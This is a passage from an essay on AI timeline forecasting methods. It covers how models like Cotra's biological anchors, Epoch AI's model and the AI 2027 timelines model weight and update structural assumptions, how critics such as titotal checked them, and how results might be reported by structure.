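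Epoch AI has replaced one polled value in its model with an estimate from data. Its researchers had put algorithmic progress at 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year. In July 2023 Epoch AI switched to measurements of computer vision, which gave 0.21 to 0.65, and in October it raised the range slightly. But the model then multiplies the measured rate by another polled number for how much faster or slower progress towards transformative AI will be than progress in computer vision. This multiplier has a median of about 0.66 in the published specification, which turns a measured improvement of 2.5 times a year into one of about 1.8 times. Epoch AI later estimated that frontier AI algorithms had been tripling in efficiency each year, so its researchers had adjusted the data in the wrong direction, as Cotra had.

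The model's default settings give a 57% probability of transformative AI by 2030. Epoch AI warns that this is not the overall view of the model's authors, and describes the model as an illustration of what well-informed extrapolation might predict. Readers therefore can't take the 57% as anyone's credence, although it is partly based on people's opinions.

A poll average is hard to interpret without the individual answers, because it doesn't show whether the group agrees. If ten people give superexponential growth an average weight of 45%, all ten may have said 45%, or five may have said 85% and the other five 5%, in which case none of them believes the published number.

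Colleagues' answers are also not independent. Kokotajlo estimates that coding uplift minus one doubles every five months. This is a longer doubling time than the staff surveys suggest, partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher. Averaging his estimate with Lifland's would therefore count some of Lifland's opinion twice.

### Updating on data

Bayesian model averaging is the standard method for revising weights in the light of data. The new weight on a hypothesis is proportional to its old weight times the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data:

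new weight on hypothesis k = wₖ × P(data | k) / [w₁ × P(data | 1) + w₂ × P(data | 2) + …].

Lifland's April 2025 weights were 45% on superexponential growth, 45% on exponential and 10% on subexponential. If new measurements were three times as likely under superexponential growth as under either of the others, multiplying each weight by its relative likelihood would give 135, 45 and 10. Dividing each by their total of 190 gives new weights of about 71%, 24% and 5%.

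The calculation is correct if the 45% is one person's credence. If it is the average of one forecaster at 85% and another at 5%, each should update separately, and the same data then move the first to 94% and the second to 14%, for an average of 54% instead of 71%. The two methods agree only if the new average gives more weight to the first forecaster, who thought the data more likely in advance. A modeller who updates a poll average as though it were one person's credence is therefore reweighting the forecasters, perhaps without noticing.

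The probability of the data under a hypothesis can be hard to determine because it depends on which parameter values the hypothesis allows. Suppose METR's data fit equally well for any d between 0.85 and 0.95, rule out all other values below 1, and are a third as likely under exponential growth as under the values that fit. If the superexponential hypothesis spreads probability evenly over d from 0.8 to 1, half of the range fits, and the data favour it over exponential growth by 1.5 to 1. If the range is instead 0.5 to 1, only a fifth of it fits, and the same data favour exponential growth by about 1.7 to 1. The result reverses only because the modeller has included lower values of d, which may be too extreme for anyone to take seriously.

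In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) warn more generally that a modeller's starting assumptions can greatly change a model's weight while barely changing its estimates. If a parameter probably lies between −1 and 1, starting from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 instead of 10 makes almost no difference to the parameter's estimated value, but it divides the model's weight by roughly ten.

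If two hypotheses give the data the same probability, the data don't change their weights. The two curves that titotal fitted to METR's series give the data nearly the same probability, so a forecaster who starts with 80% on one and 20% on the other will end with almost exactly the same weights. More measurements help only if they reach a range where the curves differ.

Forecasters can also update on an event that has not happened. Epoch AI updated its estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced it. Its method assumes that if a hypothesis about the required compute is correct, someone training at that scale would succeed about once a year on average, and that this rate halves for each tenfold reduction in compute.

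The update covers eight years of runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two years at 10²³ and one year at 10²⁵. The chance of seeing no transformative AI in that time would be about 22% if the requirement were 10²⁵ FLOP and about 95% if it were 10³⁰. The absence of transformative AI therefore multiplies the odds of the higher requirement relative to the lower one by a little over four.

Epoch AI then made an adjustment in the other direction, without such data to support it. Because the Direct Approach gives something like an upper bound, Epoch AI moved every possible requirement two sevenths of the way to 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude. For example, a requirement of 10³² FLOP, which the update on past training runs hardly affects, becomes 10³⁰ FLOP.

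### When every listed model is wrong

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the listed models is true and that we don't know which one. Timeline models don't satisfy this assumption. For example, the superexponential runs of the April model all used d = 0.9, meaning each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, but no one thought that figure was exactly right.

Bayesian model averaging can give nearly all the weight to a wrong model. In a simulation, Yao and colleagues drew data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and considered eight candidate curves of the same width, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As data accumulate, the method gives all the weight to the curve centred on 3, because it is the closest to the true one. With a thousand observations, that curve would almost certainly have more than 99.99% of the weight.

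Something similar could happen with time horizons. Suppose the true d is 0.97 and the list contains only 0.9, 1 and 1.1. With enough data, the method would probably assign almost all the probability to exponential growth (d = 1), because 1 is the closest value on the list, even though doublings were getting shorter. Adding a residual weight for "none of these" doesn't fix the calculation, because the formula needs the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and "none of these" doesn't specify one.

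Stacking avoids the assumption by choosing weights for predictive accuracy. For each observation yᵢ, the modeller fits every model to the rest of the data and records the probability pₖ(yᵢ) that model k then gives to the observation left out. The stacking weights are those that maximise

log[w₁p₁(y₁) + w₂p₂(y₁) + …] + log[w₁p₁(y₂) + w₂p₂(y₂) + …] + …,

with one term for each observation. In the bell-curve simulation, stacking kept a combination of candidates instead of settling on one, and it predicted new data better than Bayesian model averaging except in extremely small samples. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* makes the case for the method in the social sciences, where the assumption of a true model on the list is also hard to defend.

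That 2024 paper treats accurate prediction as a basic goal of statistics and argues that inferences from a model deserve little confidence if the model predicts the observed data badly.

A stacking weight of 60% is a model's share of the combination that predicts best, not a 60% credence that the model is true. Even the best combination may predict poorly. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (Yoo 2018) repeats the original paper's point that if the true process is not a weighted combination of the models, no choice of weights can reproduce it. For example, if d is 0.95, a mixture of forecasts for d = 0.9 and d = 1 has two peaks, with the right date somewhere between them.

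Yao and colleagues would prefer a larger model that contains the separate ones as special cases, and offer stacking for when building one takes too much work. The AI Futures Project built a model of this kind when it replaced its three growth categories with a continuous parameter, d.

Stacking needs many resolved forecasts, which is the greater obstacle for timeline models. With only one, it gives all the weight to whichever model assigned the outcome the higher probability, even if the difference was tiny. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, and by then the weights will no longer be useful for forecasting it. A modeller could stack on measured time horizons instead, but Yao and colleagues found that their estimates of predictive accuracy were poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. By that standard, titotal's three-parameter curves would need 15 observations, and METR's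 original series had 11. Leaving out one observation at a time also mostly tests whether a curve can fill a gap between known points, and a curve that does this well may still be years off when extended to 2030.

### How the list affects the weights

A modeller with no opinion about Cotra's anchors might weight them equally, but the result depends on how the possibilities are divided, an effect called partition dependence. Epoch AI's summary of her report counts the anchors both as six hypotheses and as four families, with the three neural network anchors as one family. The neural network family gets half the total weight if the six hypotheses are weighted equally, and a quarter if the four families are.

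In this example, with 10% reserved for "none of these", the simplified version of Cotra's model gives a 51% chance of transformative AI by 2050 under either division, because the neural network anchors include low and high compute requirements that roughly balance. Other divisions change the forecast more. If the modeller lists three versions of the lifetime anchor with nearly the same requirement, and weights all eight hypotheses equally, the chance by 2050 rises to 60%. If the modeller instead lists three versions of the evolution anchor and a single lifetime anchor, the chance falls to 40%.

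Cotra's own weights are less exposed to this problem. She set some of them by asking how likely it was that a given amount of computation, or less, would be enough, and the answer shouldn't depend on how many hypotheses lie below that amount. If a forecaster instead starts from an even split and adjusts it by intuition, the final weights may still partly depend on how the hypotheses were divided.

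Updating on data doesn't remove the effect. When Yao and colleagues added copies of the candidate centred on 4 to their simulation, Bayesian model averaging gave that candidate more weight and predicted worse. Stacking was unaffected apart from small numerical fluctuations, because a duplicate adds no new combination of forecasts. A modeller who keeps Bayesian averaging can give less initial weight to models that closely resemble one another, but must judge what counts as close.

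### Two revisions

Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. This tripled the odds, from 15:85 to 35:65. She attributed the change to both what she had observed and further thinking, and most of the reasons she ranked highest came from further thinking.

Her first reason was that she had lowered the bar for the milestone. She had previously imagined an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most of the work of machine learning research would be enough, because AI progress would then speed up so much that the other abilities would soon follow. If researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, automation that made them ten times faster would cut this to one year.

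The lower bar also changed her view of training horizons. She had put weight on long horizons because she thought a transformative AI would have to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently. In 2022 she had seen little evidence that this ability had become cheaper to train, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need it. She also added to her list a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second, compared with the average of about 32 seconds assumed in her short-horizon anchor.

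Observation played a smaller part. Progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasters' expectations, and deep learning had continued to improve with scale, though she had mostly expected that. She also found she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. None of these reasons directly corrected her estimate of past algorithmic progress, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later identified as the main error. She did expect future research to progress faster than her original trend because of more investment and help from AI.

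Cotra also listed pressures on her judgement. A large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable, which gave her a reason to change her dates too little. She was also under pressure to move them earlier, because most of her friends expected AI soon and she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and almost none that they were too early.

Lifland later came to think his 45% probability of superexponential growth was too low, and he based that view even less on data. He didn't regard the recent acceleration in METR's measurements as strong evidence, and relied instead on the arguments about infinite horizons and about skills that carry over to longer tasks.

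Bayesian model averaging starts from weights that already take every known argument into account, and changes them only when new data arrive. So a forecaster who discovers that an old argument is stronger than it seemed has to go back and change the starting weight by hand. This can be reasonable, but a reader who rejects the argument has no reason to adopt the new weight.

Data limited Lifland's choice of d in the December model. He rejected values as low as 0.7 partly because they reproduced past time horizons badly. In choosing among the remaining values, he relied substantially on his intuitions about long tasks, mainly because there was little other evidence.

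## Checking whether a rival view is really in the model

Many weights and shape parameters depend on judgement, so a forecaster who disagrees with the modellers will want to enter her own values. Most of the published models let her. But the resulting date may still not reflect her own view, because it also depends on parts of the model that she can't adjust or hasn't noticed.

The April 2025 *AI 2027* model is a good one to examine for such problems because its code is public and only about 300 lines long. The AI Futures Project also offered to pay for useful criticism, and titotal and Peter Johnson each earned $500. Their findings and the modellers' replies suggest seven checks readers can run on any timeline model.

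### Compare the label with the equation

In the time-horizon version of the April model, Lifland gave "exponential" growth a 45% weight. But horizons in those runs did not double at regular intervals, because the model sped up research in every run.

The model measured progress in months of work at the 2024 pace. If a superhuman coder is P such months away, then after p of them software research runs at

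V = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^(p/P)

times its 2024 speed. Here m₀ is the speed-up from AI at the start and m₁ is the speed-up when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland's medians were about 1.1 and 8.5. The model then averaged V with 1, on the assumption that AI would not speed up the growth of computing power.

Suppose that doublings take 4.5 months at the 2024 pace and the threshold is Lifland's horizon of 10 years. Early doublings take a little over four months, those halfway to the threshold take 2.2 months, and the last takes about one month. Reaching the threshold takes 38 months, compared with 73 if the doubling time stayed constant. Even the "subexponential" runs eventually accelerate, with doublings that lengthen to about six months and then shorten to about four and a half.

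When titotal pointed this out, the AI Futures Project replied that the curve is exponential in effective compute, though not in calendar time. It agreed that the label could confuse people, and added that the label describes the curve before accounting for AI's help with research. Modelling that help separately from the curve is good practice. But a reader who took the 45% as the weight on METR's trend simply continuing was mistaken, because the April model gave that view no weight.

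### Enter the rival's assumptions and look for the rival's date

METR's original extrapolation, in which horizons keep doubling about every seven months, is a convenient test because it is so simple. On titotal's reading, it predicts the superhuman coder in 2031 with Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months, and in 2035 with Lifland's threshold of 10 years.

The table uses the April model's equations with Lifland's threshold. The dates are counted from April 2025 and leave out the few months the model adds for the AI to become cheap and fast enough.

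| Settings, all with the "exponential" curve | Wait in months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-month doublings, research speed-up on | 38 | June 2028 |
| 7-month doublings, research speed-up on | 60 | Spring 2030 |
| 4.5-month doublings, research speed-up off | 73 | May 2031 |
| 7-month doublings, research speed-up off | 114 | October 2034 |

The last row is close to titotal's 2035, and the same settings with Jurkovic's threshold give January 2031. So the model can produce METR's forecast, but only if the user changes the curve, the doubling time and the speed-up together. A user who only switched to the exponential curve would get a date more than six years too early.

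The same test works for other views. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, each with its own story about AI progress, and endorsed none of them. The April equations can produce four of them: the model's own superexponential curve, a steeper one in which each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, METR's trend, and an exponential trend at the faster pace of 2024 and 2025. They cannot produce the quadratic curve or the one that levels off at ten hours.

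In the December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project invites users who reject superexponential growth to choose an exponential or subexponential trend. Kokotajlo's run with an exponential trend gave 2034. That result is not METR's forecast, because he kept his other settings, including those for AI's help with research and a future slowdown in the growth of computing power.

### Ask whether the other parameters keep their meaning

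Kokotajlo was not sure that he should have left his other settings unchanged. He most doubted his setting for the time horizon that an automated coder needs, because of how he defines a horizon. On his definition, if an AI has a horizon of one month, a company does better to use the AI for coding tasks much shorter than a month and to hire a person for much longer ones. Because of the argument from infinite horizons, he thinks that horizons defined this way can't grow exponentially forever, so anyone who insists on exponential growth must mean something else by a horizon. In that case, the number he chose for the automated coder no longer has a clear meaning.

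He has considered thresholds of one month and a hundred years, which are about ten doublings apart. At four months per doubling, that gap would take almost three and a half years to cover, before counting any help from AI. So under exponential growth, reinterpreting the threshold could move his date by about as much as changing the curve did.

The more elaborate version of the April model had a similar problem. It started extrapolating horizons from the future date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that horizons would be doubling about every three months by then, partly because superexponential growth would already have shortened the doubling time. But they used three months in every run, including the exponential ones, where the doubling time should not have shortened. The AI Futures Project agreed that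 this was not ideal and said the forecasters had wanted one estimate for both kinds of growth.

There was also a mismatch in the other direction. Lifland assumed three-month doublings when estimating how long AI would take to cope with more complex engineering. But in the superexponential runs, about eight further doublings would have happened by that stage, each taking 10% less time than the one before, so the doubling time would have been well under a month and a half. The AI Futures Project conceded that titotal might be right about this.

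Modellers could avoid such mismatches by asking forecasters to estimate some parameters separately under each structure. A forecaster would give one estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs if growth is exponential, and another if it is superexponential. This requires more guesses, but each would at least answer a definite question.

Correlations between parameters raise the same issue. In the December model, early automation tends to go with a fast takeoff, meaning rapid progress from the automated coder to superintelligence. Kokotajlo suspects that late automation might also bring an extremely fast takeoff, because companies would have so much computing power by then. Someone who holds that view has to change how the parameters depend on one another, because changing their medians won't capture it.

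### List what every setting shares

Cotra's six anchors shared one estimate of algorithmic progress, so an error in it affected all of them. The first two models from the AI Futures Project depended on METR's time horizons in much the same way. A user could choose any curve and threshold but would still be extrapolating METR's measurements.

METR corrected those measurements in March 2026. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, the method fits a curve to each AI's results:

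P(success on a task of length t) = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β],

where h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). By mistake, the fitting procedure also penalised large values of β, which made all the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%.

The correction generally raised the 80% horizons, however, because a steeper curve keeps success rates high up to longer tasks before they drop. The *AI 2027* model and its successor both use 80% horizons, so recent AIs generally looked stronger by the measure in these forecasts, even though they looked weaker by METR's headline measure. A reader who heard only about the 20% reduction would probably have moved the forecast dates in the wrong direction.

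Other reasonable choices about the data can matter more than this mistake did. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about seven, mainly because the model had done very well on RE-Bench. In another test, METR pretended that Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve its record, yet its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, because the curve became steeper once it no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks. Kokotajlo had pointed out this oddity in the AI Futures Project's December announcement. He also noted that METR tended to time more skilled people on the longer tasks, so an hour may not mean quite the same thing at both ends of the scale.

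METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. It uses only about 230 tasks, and the resulting error bars often extend by a factor of two in each direction. The long tasks are especially uncertain. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* similarly objects that the range from one to four hours, where the leading AIs made their progress in 2025, contained just 14 tasks.

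The effect on a forecast depends on whether the error is the same for every AI. If METR overstates all horizons by a factor of two, the milestone is one doubling further away than it seems, which adds 4.5 months under exponential growth. If instead the horizon was right two years ago and is now twice the true value, the true doubling time over those two years was about 5.5 months rather than 4.5, and this slower pace applies to every remaining doubling. At Lifland's threshold, the wait grows by about 22 months, even without any speed-up from AI.

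None of this helps a rival who thinks METR is measuring the wrong thing. Horizons for writing or forecasting, for example, might follow very different curves from those for software. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the original work's main authors, warns that a horizon is not the length of time an AI can work on its own, and argues that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

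With the two methods that the AI Futures Project added in 2026, someone with such a rival view can extrapolate coding uplift or revenue instead of horizons. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters' own dates became only slightly earlier when they added these methods. This is mildly reassuring about their reliance on horizons, though the same people chose the required levels for all three methods.

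### Run the model backwards

A backcast runs a model into the past to see whether it reproduces what happened. When titotal did this with the April model, research in 2022 appeared to run at about 0.6 times the 2024 pace, which would mean progress had become about two-thirds faster by 2025. This conflicts with an earlier estimate by Jurkovic, a co-author of the model, that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30% between 2022 and 2024.

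The cause was the formula for V, which keeps shrinking towards zero as p becomes more negative. If V is the speed of research with AI relative to research without it, it should never fall below 1. Lifland had meant to apply the formula to the speed-up minus one and then add the one back. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the corrected formula gives a speed-up of 1.87 instead of 3.06. In the simplified exponential run above, the correction lengthens the wait from 38 months to almost 48. The AI Futures Project found that it delayed the median of its full model by nine months.

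A backcast can also reveal whether the modellers gave a rival view sensible parameters. METR's data put GPT-3, released in mid-2020, at an 80% horizon of about two seconds. Working back from 15 minutes in February 2025, and ignoring AI's help with research, the curves give:

| Curve | GPT-3's horizon |
|---|---|
| Superexponential, 4.5-month doublings at the end, d = 0.9 | 4 seconds |
| Exponential, 4.5-month doublings | 0.14 seconds |
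| Exponential, 7-month doublings | 3 seconds |

Few people who believe in exponential growth would have drawn the model's exponential curve, which seems to fit past data much worse than the superexponential one. Those who trust the long-run trend would use a doubling time of seven months, which fits about as well as the superexponential curve. Those who think a faster trend began in 2024 would not extend it back to 2020. The AI Futures Project had expected its exponential runs to fit the past poorly because it had chosen a doubling time shorter than the historical one. The poor fit is therefore a reason to doubt that combination of settings, but not exponential growth in general.

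The AI Futures Project also gives little weight to results from before GPT-3.5, which come from a different set of tasks, and doubts that GPT-3's two seconds mean much. This is reasonable, although titotal wondered why eight seconds for GPT-3.5 should be meaningful if two seconds for GPT-3 is not. The project admitted that the corrected superexponential curve fits the past well largely by luck, since nobody had tried a backcast before publication. A backcast would have revealed the mistake in the formula.

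### Compare the write-up with the code

The first step in the more elaborate version of the April model was to estimate when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, roughly the level of the best people. Lifland and Jurkovic described fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores. The data could not determine where this curve would level off, so they assumed a ceiling of about 2. The fit gave a date between early 2026 and early 2027.

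But titotal found that the simulation code drew the date from a range each forecaster had entered by hand, not from the fit. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The forecasters had looked at the curve and then used their own judgement.

The AI Futures Project defended this. Lifland thought the fit expressed too little uncertainty, and the write-up included the forecasters' differing estimates. titotal had at first accused the project of leaving those estimates out, but withdrew the charge. The project agreed that the description was unclear and changed it to explain that the fit had only informed the forecasts.

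Adjusting a fit by judgement is legitimate, but readers need to know which number the simulation uses. A sceptic might think that AI will never score above 1.4 on RE-Bench. If she set the ceiling in the write-up to 1.4, the published curve would never reach the 1.5 milestone, but the simulation would give the same dates as before. The simplest way to catch this kind of problem is to change an input to an absurd value and see whether the output changes.

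A graph on the *AI 2027* website failed the same comparison. According to its caption, each doubling of the time horizon was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%, and the curve had not come from the model. The AI Futures Project later discovered that the graph's code had applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a different shape. By then Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, another of the scenario's authors, had used the graph to argue that newly released AIs matched the forecast.

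The project apologised, but pointed out that a typical run of the real model had lower horizons in 2025 than the graph did. The new results would therefore have looked even more favourable against the real model. This answers the suspicion that the graph exaggerated the evidence, but readers were still comparing new data with a curve that didn't come from any version of the model.

### Look at the defaults

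Even if a model can represent a rival view, most readers see only the default result. When the AI Futures Model appeared in December 2025, its website used Lifland's parameters by default. A note in the corner explained this, but several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, implied that the displayed forecast was Kokotajlo's. The AI Futures Project corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and changed the default to Kokotajlo's parameters. That should prevent this mistake, though any default favours one forecaster over the others.

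The graph at the top of the April forecast showed three forecasts side by side, including one from the forecasting group FutureSearch with a median of 2032. Lifland hoped readers would see how much the choice of parameters mattered. But all three forecasts used the same equations, so readers couldn't tell from the graph how much the equations mattered.

It also helps to count the controls that someone with a rival view has to find. On a website with only a few prominent sliders, such as the AI Futures Model's, a reader may adjust one slider, see the date move by a year, and conclude that her disagreement changes the forecast by a year. In the April model, METR's forecast required three changes. If even one of those controls is hard to find, few visitors will see the date that the view implies, even though the model can represent it.

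### How much the fixed structure mattered

The corrections to the April model give an idea of how much its forecast can depend on parts that no user could adjust. Fixing the bugs and weaknesses that titotal and Johnson found, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

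Lifland's May revisions account for 18 months of this 27-month delay, and the mistake in the speed-up formula accounts for the other nine. In the original model, choosing between superexponential and exponential growth moved the date by 20 months. Much of the published debate was about that choice, but it affected the date less than faults in parts of the model that had no setting.

The December 2025 rebuild changed the forecast even more. The AI Futures Project reports that the rebuild moved its forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later, and attributes more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence. In the comparison that gives five years, the project attributes only about 0.6 years to 80% horizons growing more slowly than it had expected. The new model gives a 9% chance that the superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date, compared with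 50% in the old model.

The old model's range of dates could not reflect a missing equation for diminishing returns, but Lifland had allowed for such mistakes informally. When he published the April forecast, his own median was 2030, later than the median of either version of the model, mostly because he expected the factors they left out to cause delays.

### Free parameters and unstated judgement

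titotal concluded that the April model was bad, and that people should not base life decisions on it. By his count, even a simplified version of the superexponential curve with research speed-ups has six parameters, the full time-horizon model has nine, and the more elaborate version has about five more. With so many parameters and only 11 data points, a modeller can produce almost any date and find a plausible reason for each setting. One commenter on the critique suspected that the authors had, in effect, tuned the details until the results matched their intuitions.

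Lifland partly agreed. He had tried not to fit the parameters to his existing beliefs but thought he had probably done so to some extent. He also accepted that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

He and Kokotajlo still defend publishing it. People have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, such as whether to spend years at law school. Without a model, they will rely on a guess that nobody can inspect. titotal recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty, but the AI Futures Project replies that following this advice also requires probabilities. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next thousand years and someone who takes the AI companies' predictions somewhat seriously are both very uncertain, but they should make different plans.

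Writing the judgement down also lets other people find errors in it. For example, Kokotajlo describes looking into the details of a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI. He found that its estimate of the computation needed to run a transformative AI was eight to ten orders of magnitude higher than for GPT-4, which he thought was far too high. If Sanders had published only a probability, Kokotajlo could have disagreed with it but could not have said where it went wrong.

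The critics are right when someone presents the date as evidence independent of its authors' judgement. If the authors already expected AI around 2027 and chose most of the parameters themselves, a model that gives 2027 adds little for an outsider who doesn't share their intuitions. Some of *AI 2027*'s defenders cited the amount of supporting research as a reason to take the scenario seriously, and Lifland acknowledged that people could read too much into this. A more modest defence is that the model was only meant to check that the scenario did not contradict known trends, though titotal's six curves show that this check is easy to pass.

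The modellers are right if the alternative is making the same judgement without writing anything down, provided that the model can sometimes change their minds. There is some evidence that theirs can. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in large part because of the April model. In December he noticed that the new model gave later dates than his intuition, and he mostly went with the model. The critics' description would have fitted if he had instead adjusted the parameters until the model matched his intuition.

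The modellers' case also depends on someone looking for the faults and on readers hearing about them. titotal published his critique quickly, within about three months of the forecast. But by the team's own account, almost a million people had visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks. Probably only a minority of them opened the timelines forecast, and fewer still would have learned that its median later moved by more than two years.

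## Reporting results by structure and allowing for structures left out

Most people who hear about a timeline model hear a single date, usually its median. When the structures behind the forecast disagree, that date may be one nobody expects. Suppose structure A gives the milestone a mean date of 2030 with a standard deviation of 3 years, and structure B gives it a mean date of 2042 with a standard deviation of 6 years. If both forecasts are normal distributions and are weighted equally, the median of the mixture is 2034. A forecaster who accepts A is 91% confident that the milestone will arrive before then, while one who accepts B is 91% confident that it will arrive later.

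It is more informative to print the forecast under each structure, the weights, and the mixture:

| Forecast | Weight | Median | 80% interval | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure A | 50% | 2030 | 2026–2034 | 50% | 95% | over 99% |
| Structure B | 50% | 2042 | 2034–2050 | 2% | 12% | 37% |
| Mixture | | 2034 | 2027–2047 | 26% | 54% | 68% |

A reader who puts 80% on structure B can calculate her own probability by 2035 (29%) from the first two rows, but not from the mixture alone.

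The choice of structure also affects how large a revision looks. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model puts the superhuman coder five years later than the superexponential version of its April model did, but only 3.25 years later than the exponential version did. The project uses the superexponential version as the baseline when it explains the revision.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from structure

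The variance of a forecast is the square of its standard deviation. For a mixture, it is the sum of the average variance within the structures and the variance between their means. The mean of the mixture above is 2036, so the two parts are

within structures: 0.5 × 3² + 0.5 × 6² = 22.5

between structures: 0.5 × (2030 − 2036)² + 0.5 × (2042 − 2036)² = 36.

The total variance is 58.5, and structure accounts for about 62% of it. Learning which structure is right would reduce the variance by that share on average.

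Now suppose the modeller puts 90% on A and 10% on B. The variance within structures falls to 11.7 and the variance between them to about 13, so structure still accounts for about 53% of the total. But the median is now mid-2030, only a few months later than for A alone, so a reader given only the median would not see how much the disagreement with B adds to the variance. If the weights are reversed, structure's share falls to 28%, because B's own forecast is so uncertain.

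The variance of the arrival date can't be used if some structures imply that the milestone never arrives, because "never" can't be averaged with dates. The modeller can instead split the variance in whether the milestone arrives by a particular year, which is p(1 − p) if the probability of arrival by then is p. In the example with equal weights, structure accounts for 69% of this variance for 2035 but only 5% for 2050, by which time the milestone has probably arrived under both structures. Whether the dispute matters therefore depends on how far ahead the reader is planning.

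### Settings that interact

Modellers often measure the effect of a setting by changing only that setting. This can be misleading when the effect of one setting depends on another. Checking two switches for this takes four runs, one for each combination.

The equations of the April 2025 model provide an example. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, and d = 0.9 in the superexponential runs, the waits in months for Lifland's 10-year threshold are:

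| | AI speeds up research | No speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential growth | 19 | 37 |
| Exponential growth | 38 | 73 |

From a starting wait of 19 months, changing only the curve adds 19 months, and removing only the speed-up adds 18. Adding both effects to the starting wait gives 56 months, but the model's wait with both changes is 73 months. The extra 17 months are the interaction. In this model, the speed-up shortens any wait by 48%, so it saves more months when the wait is longer. Measured in percentages instead of months, the effects show no interaction here, but in most models they do not simply multiply.

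Kokotajlo's comparison in the December model gives dates for three of the four combinations of growth type and doubling time. The automated coder arrives in 2029 with his usual settings, which include superexponential growth, in 2034 with exponential growth, and in 2030 with exponential growth and a four-month doubling time. He gives no date for superexponential growth with a four-month doubling time. The shorter doubling time brings the date forward by four years under exponential growth, but it can't do the same under superexponential growth, because the automated coder would then have arrived in 2025, before he published. The effect of the doubling time must therefore depend on the type of growth, but the three published dates don't show by how much.

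The number of runs doubles with each extra switch, so ten switches require 1,024 runs. Few readers would look through them all, so a modeller has to choose the combinations that people believe. Someone who doubts superexponential growth may well also doubt that AI speeds up research much, and she needs a run that changes both assumptions.

Numerical inputs can also depend on each other in ways that a run with best guesses leaves out. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) gives three estimates of how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. A rough calculation that assumes no help from AI gives eight years, because effective compute must grow by four orders of magnitude at half an order of magnitude a year. The full model gives five years with his best-guess inputs, and the median of the simulations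 is three years.

The simulations use the same equations as the five-year run. If full automation requires relatively little compute, the gap can't be very large. Excluding impossible combinations lowers the median gap to about 3.3 orders of magnitude, which shortens the median time to about four years. Allowing that AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy shortens it by another year.

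### Treating structure as a random input

Global sensitivity analysis varies all of a model's inputs together and measures how much of the variance in the output comes from each. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis: The Primer* (2008), Saltelli and colleagues allow one input to be a trigger that selects the model. In a timeline model, each simulation then draws a structure according to the weights, draws values for that structure's parameters, and records the resulting date.

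The first-order index for structure is the share of the variance that comes from differences between the structures' average dates:

S = Var(E[date | structure]) / Var(date).

For A and B with equal weights, this is the 62% calculated above. A total-effect index also includes the input's interactions with other inputs. If each switch in the April example is on in half of the runs, the curve accounts for 50% of the variance by itself, the research speed-up for 45%, and their interaction for 5%. The total effects are therefore 55% and 50%, which add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction. An interaction that produces 5% of the variance can still add 17 months for somebody who rejects both mechanisms, so these indices don't replace the four separate dates.

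The indices also depend on the weights. If B has a weight of 1%, structure accounts for 13% of the variance. If B has no weight, the index is zero, however different B's forecast is. A low index may therefore mean that the structures agree, or that the modeller gave one of them very little weight.

The analyses published with Davidson's model are less ambitious. Epoch AI published two summaries of Monte Carlo results, one using a more aggressive distribution for the compute required. It also compared several scenarios side by side and published what it describes as a superficial analysis of which parameters matter most. That analysis holds the equations fixed. The scenarios show how different assumptions change the forecast, but they have no weights, so a reader can't tell how much of the overall uncertainty comes from the choice between them.

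The AI Futures Project also published what it calls a basic sensitivity analysis. The model represents the dispute over superexponential growth with a parameter, d, so an ordinary sensitivity analysis can measure the dispute's importance by varying d. This kind of analysis can't measure the effect of using METR's time horizons, because every run of the December model uses them.

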